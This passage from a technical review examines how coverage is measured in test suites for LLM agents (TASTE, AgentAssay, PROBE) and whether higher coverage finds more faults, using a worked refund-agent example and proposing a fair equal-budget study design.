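*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a benchmark's tasks are, using the tool sequence that solves each task. It has two main measures. The first is the average edit distance between sequences, where replacing a tool with a similar one adds less distance than replacing it with one of a different kind. The second is the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct runs of consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs, for run lengths from two to six.

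Neither figure compares the tests with everything they could have covered. The refund agent's routine case has four pairs of consecutive calls, all different, so its ratio for pairs is 4/4, or 100%. Adding the test `verify`, `look_up`, `close` brings one new pair and one repeat, which lowers the ratio to 5/6, or 83%, although the suite now covers more pairs. The ratio measures how little a suite repeats itself and is useful only for comparing suites of similar size.

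TASTE samples tool sequences first, then writes tasks to fit them. A simple statistical model proposes sequences by choosing each tool based on the previous two, and a language model checks whether each sequence is plausible. TASTE then groups similar sequences and builds a task around a typical one from each group. Its tasks had an average edit distance up to 124% higher and a type-token ratio up to 111% higher than the same number of tasks from τ²-bench.

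Agents did worse on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 as the simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecom tasks. Variety may not explain the drop, because TASTE also made the tasks harder by adding uncooperative customers and misleading database records. In a separate comparison, those changes alone lowered success by 36–55% when Gemini 3 made them. To isolate the effect of variety, Keren and colleagues would have to compare varied and repetitive sets of tasks at the same difficulty.

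### AgentAssay's five measures

AgentAssay combines five coverage measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Tool coverage is the share of available tools that the agent called.
- Path coverage is the number of different action sequences seen, divided by a Chao1 estimate of how many exist.
- State coverage depends on the number of different states seen, after an abstraction has grouped similar situations.
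- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme argument values, such as the largest permitted refund, that a test used or came close to.
- Model coverage is the share of intended language models that the tester tried.

Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero in any one makes the total zero.

As with a recovered graph, coverage based on the Chao1 estimate is 100% whenever no sequence has occurred exactly once. Finding a new sequence can also lower coverage. For example, with ten different sequences, six seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is 19 sequences and coverage is 53%. If the next run produces an eleventh, the estimate rises to 23.25 and coverage falls to 47%.

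State coverage has no true denominator at all. If the tests have reached k different states, it is

1 − e^(−k/λ),

where λ is the expected number of states for that kind of agent. Bhardwaj chose this form because an open-ended agent has no fixed total of states. The refund agent does have a known total of five, so it can show how the measure behaves.

| States reached | True coverage | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
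|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 81% | 63% | 39% |

Even with the correct value, λ = 5, a suite that reaches all five of the agent's states scores 63%. It would need to reach 15 states to score 95%. With λ = 3, a suite that reaches only three states also scores 63%.

A tester estimates λ from early runs, which Bhardwaj acknowledges is circular. Poor exploration in those runs also inflates the score. If they reach only three of the five states, the tester sets λ to 3 and the complete suite scores 81%, compared with 63% if they had reached all five.

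With a fixed λ and a fixed abstraction, the measure still ranks one agent's suites correctly by the number of states they reach, as a plain count would. The choice of λ matters more when a company sets a minimum, as AgentAssay allows for its overall score. If the minimum is 90% and the refund agent's suite is as complete as possible on every measure, its overall score is 91% with λ = 5, which passes, but 83% with λ = 10, so the release goes to a person for review.

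The measures described so far also treat violations differently.

| Measure | Denominator | Effect of a violation on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Constraints in the relevant skills | Counts as covered |
| Huang | All rules, then the runs where each applied | Recorded separately |
| Mishra and colleagues | All policies | Raises it |
| Fu and colleagues | Specifications for each task | Lowers it |
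| Keren and colleagues | Tool combinations in the suite itself | None |
| Bhardwaj, state measure | None, only the chosen λ | None |

### What software studies found

Bhardwaj proposes that if one test suite scores at least as high as another on all five coverage measures, it will find at least as many distinct faults in expectation, under "mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". Software testers have studied whether higher coverage goes with better fault detection in ordinary programs, with mixed results.

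Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites by drawing random tests from the existing suites of five large Java programs. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Larger suites covered more code and caught more faults, but among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Stricter coverage criteria didn't predict fault detection any better. The suites in the comparison between AdaT² and AgentEval also differed in size, so that comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size.

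That study measured coverage of code, whereas Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, studied formal models, which are closer to a policy machine. They used a model checker to generate test suites that met state, transition and decision coverage. The suites exercised only a small part of the model's behaviour and found faults poorly. The refund agent's 19-test suite has a similar weakness, since it covers all 25 transitions but misses the carried-over confirmation.

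The most relevant evidence for an enforcer comes from Holt, Briand and Torkar's *Empirical Evaluations on the Cost-Effectiveness of State-Based Testing* (2014). They generated test suites from state machines of an industrial control system and ran them against 26 real faults collected in a field study. Tests of the specified behaviour missed 11 faults. All 11 were sneak paths, where the software accepts an event that the model doesn't allow in that state. Tests that tried such events caught all of them. The equivalent tests for the refund agent try calls that the enforcer should refuse. Simplifying the state machine cut testing effort by 85% but reduced fault detection by 24–37%.

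The three studies used different systems and faults, so their numbers can't be combined. But the studies suggest that what is covered, how a generator covers it, and how large the suite is can all matter more than the coverage percentage.

### When Bhardwaj's proposition holds

The proposition is true in a simple case. Suppose every possible fault is a wrong answer in one cell of the refund table, and the enforcer always moves to the right state. A suite that tries 20 of the 25 cells then finds 20 of the 25 possible faults. More generally, adding tests to a suite never reduces the number of faults it finds, if the oracle is reliable and the results are deterministic.

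A higher coverage score doesn't mean that one suite contains the other, however. Consider two scripted suites for an enforcer with the carry-over fault:

- Suite A contains the routine refund case and `verify`, `look_up`, `close`.
- Suite B contains only `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund`, with a different order in the second `look_up`.

Suite A covers all five tools and all five states, while suite B covers four of each. If the tester runs every test twice, both suites score 100% for path coverage. They can also use the same model and the same extreme values. Suite A therefore scores at least as high on every measure, but only suite B finds the fault.

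The proposition is about averages over many faults, so one counterexample doesn't disprove it. But it fails if most faults resemble this one, so the "mild regularity conditions" would have to rule that out. That is a strong assumption for an enforcer, where forgotten flags and other errors in remembered state are likely.

Bhardwaj cites AgentAssay's experiments as support, but the published results cover tokens, costs, response times and changes in behaviour. They don't compare coverage with the number of faults found.

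### Evidence from agents

Among experiments on agents, Lin and colleagues' comparison of ways to write boundary tests comes closest to testing whether higher coverage reveals more faults, because it allowed the same number of tests for each method. Covering more boundaries didn't clearly reveal more faults. AgentEval reports how many planted faults its tests caught but doesn't compare suites with high and low coverage, so it doesn't settle the question either.

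PROBE's results also show that a tester can produce more violations while breaking fewer policies. One version of the trained tester produced 1,914 violations per 100 conversations but broke only 11 of the 20 policies, while another produced 836 and broke 12. Both figures use the original, less reliable scoring. A company that fixed only the most frequent violations could therefore overlook some policies entirely. But PROBE defines coverage by the violations it finds, so it can't show whether testing more policies helps a tester find more faults.

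The evidence that higher coverage finds more faults in agents is weak, mainly because few experiments have tested it directly. For the same reason, it is too early to conclude that coverage has no value.

### A fair comparison at equal budget

Researchers could test the question on an enforcer with little effort. They could generate thousands of faulty versions by changing its answers, next states and stored flags. For each coverage criterion, they would build many suites with the same total number of actions, then compare their detection rates with those of random suites of the same length. They would need several suites per criterion because detection depends partly on chance. In the refund agent example, one W-method suite can detect the carry-over fault while another of equal size misses it.

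A live agent needs a more careful design:

1. Choose the faults before choosing the suites, and include real past failures where possible. Bhardwaj lists four places to plant others: the prompt, the tools, the model and the context. For the refund agent, one planted fault could be a prompt without the instruction to ask for the customer's agreement.
2. Give every method the same budget, including the cost of generating tests. TASTE's new tasks cost $725 to create, more than the $520 spent on evaluating agents with them. PROBE's training also belongs in its budget.
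3. Build suites with different coverage but the same number of tests, similar conversation lengths and the same oracle.
4. Run each suite several times on the original agent and on every faulty version. Count a fault as found only if the failure rate is clearly higher than on the original, since a flaky test would otherwise seem to find every fault.
5. Compare the number of distinct faults found. A hundred failed runs caused by one missing instruction are still one fault.

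The number of faults limits what such a study can show. Suppose one suite finds every fault the other finds, plus five more. If the two suites were equally good, five faults found by only one suite would still all be found by the same suite, whichever it was, about 6% of the time. With six such faults, this would happen about 3% of the time.

With 30 faults, two suites of 50 tests and ten repetitions, the faulty versions alone need 30,000 runs. These would cost $900 at about three cents a run, the average in Bhardwaj's experiments, or $150,000 at $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's range for complex agents on leading models.
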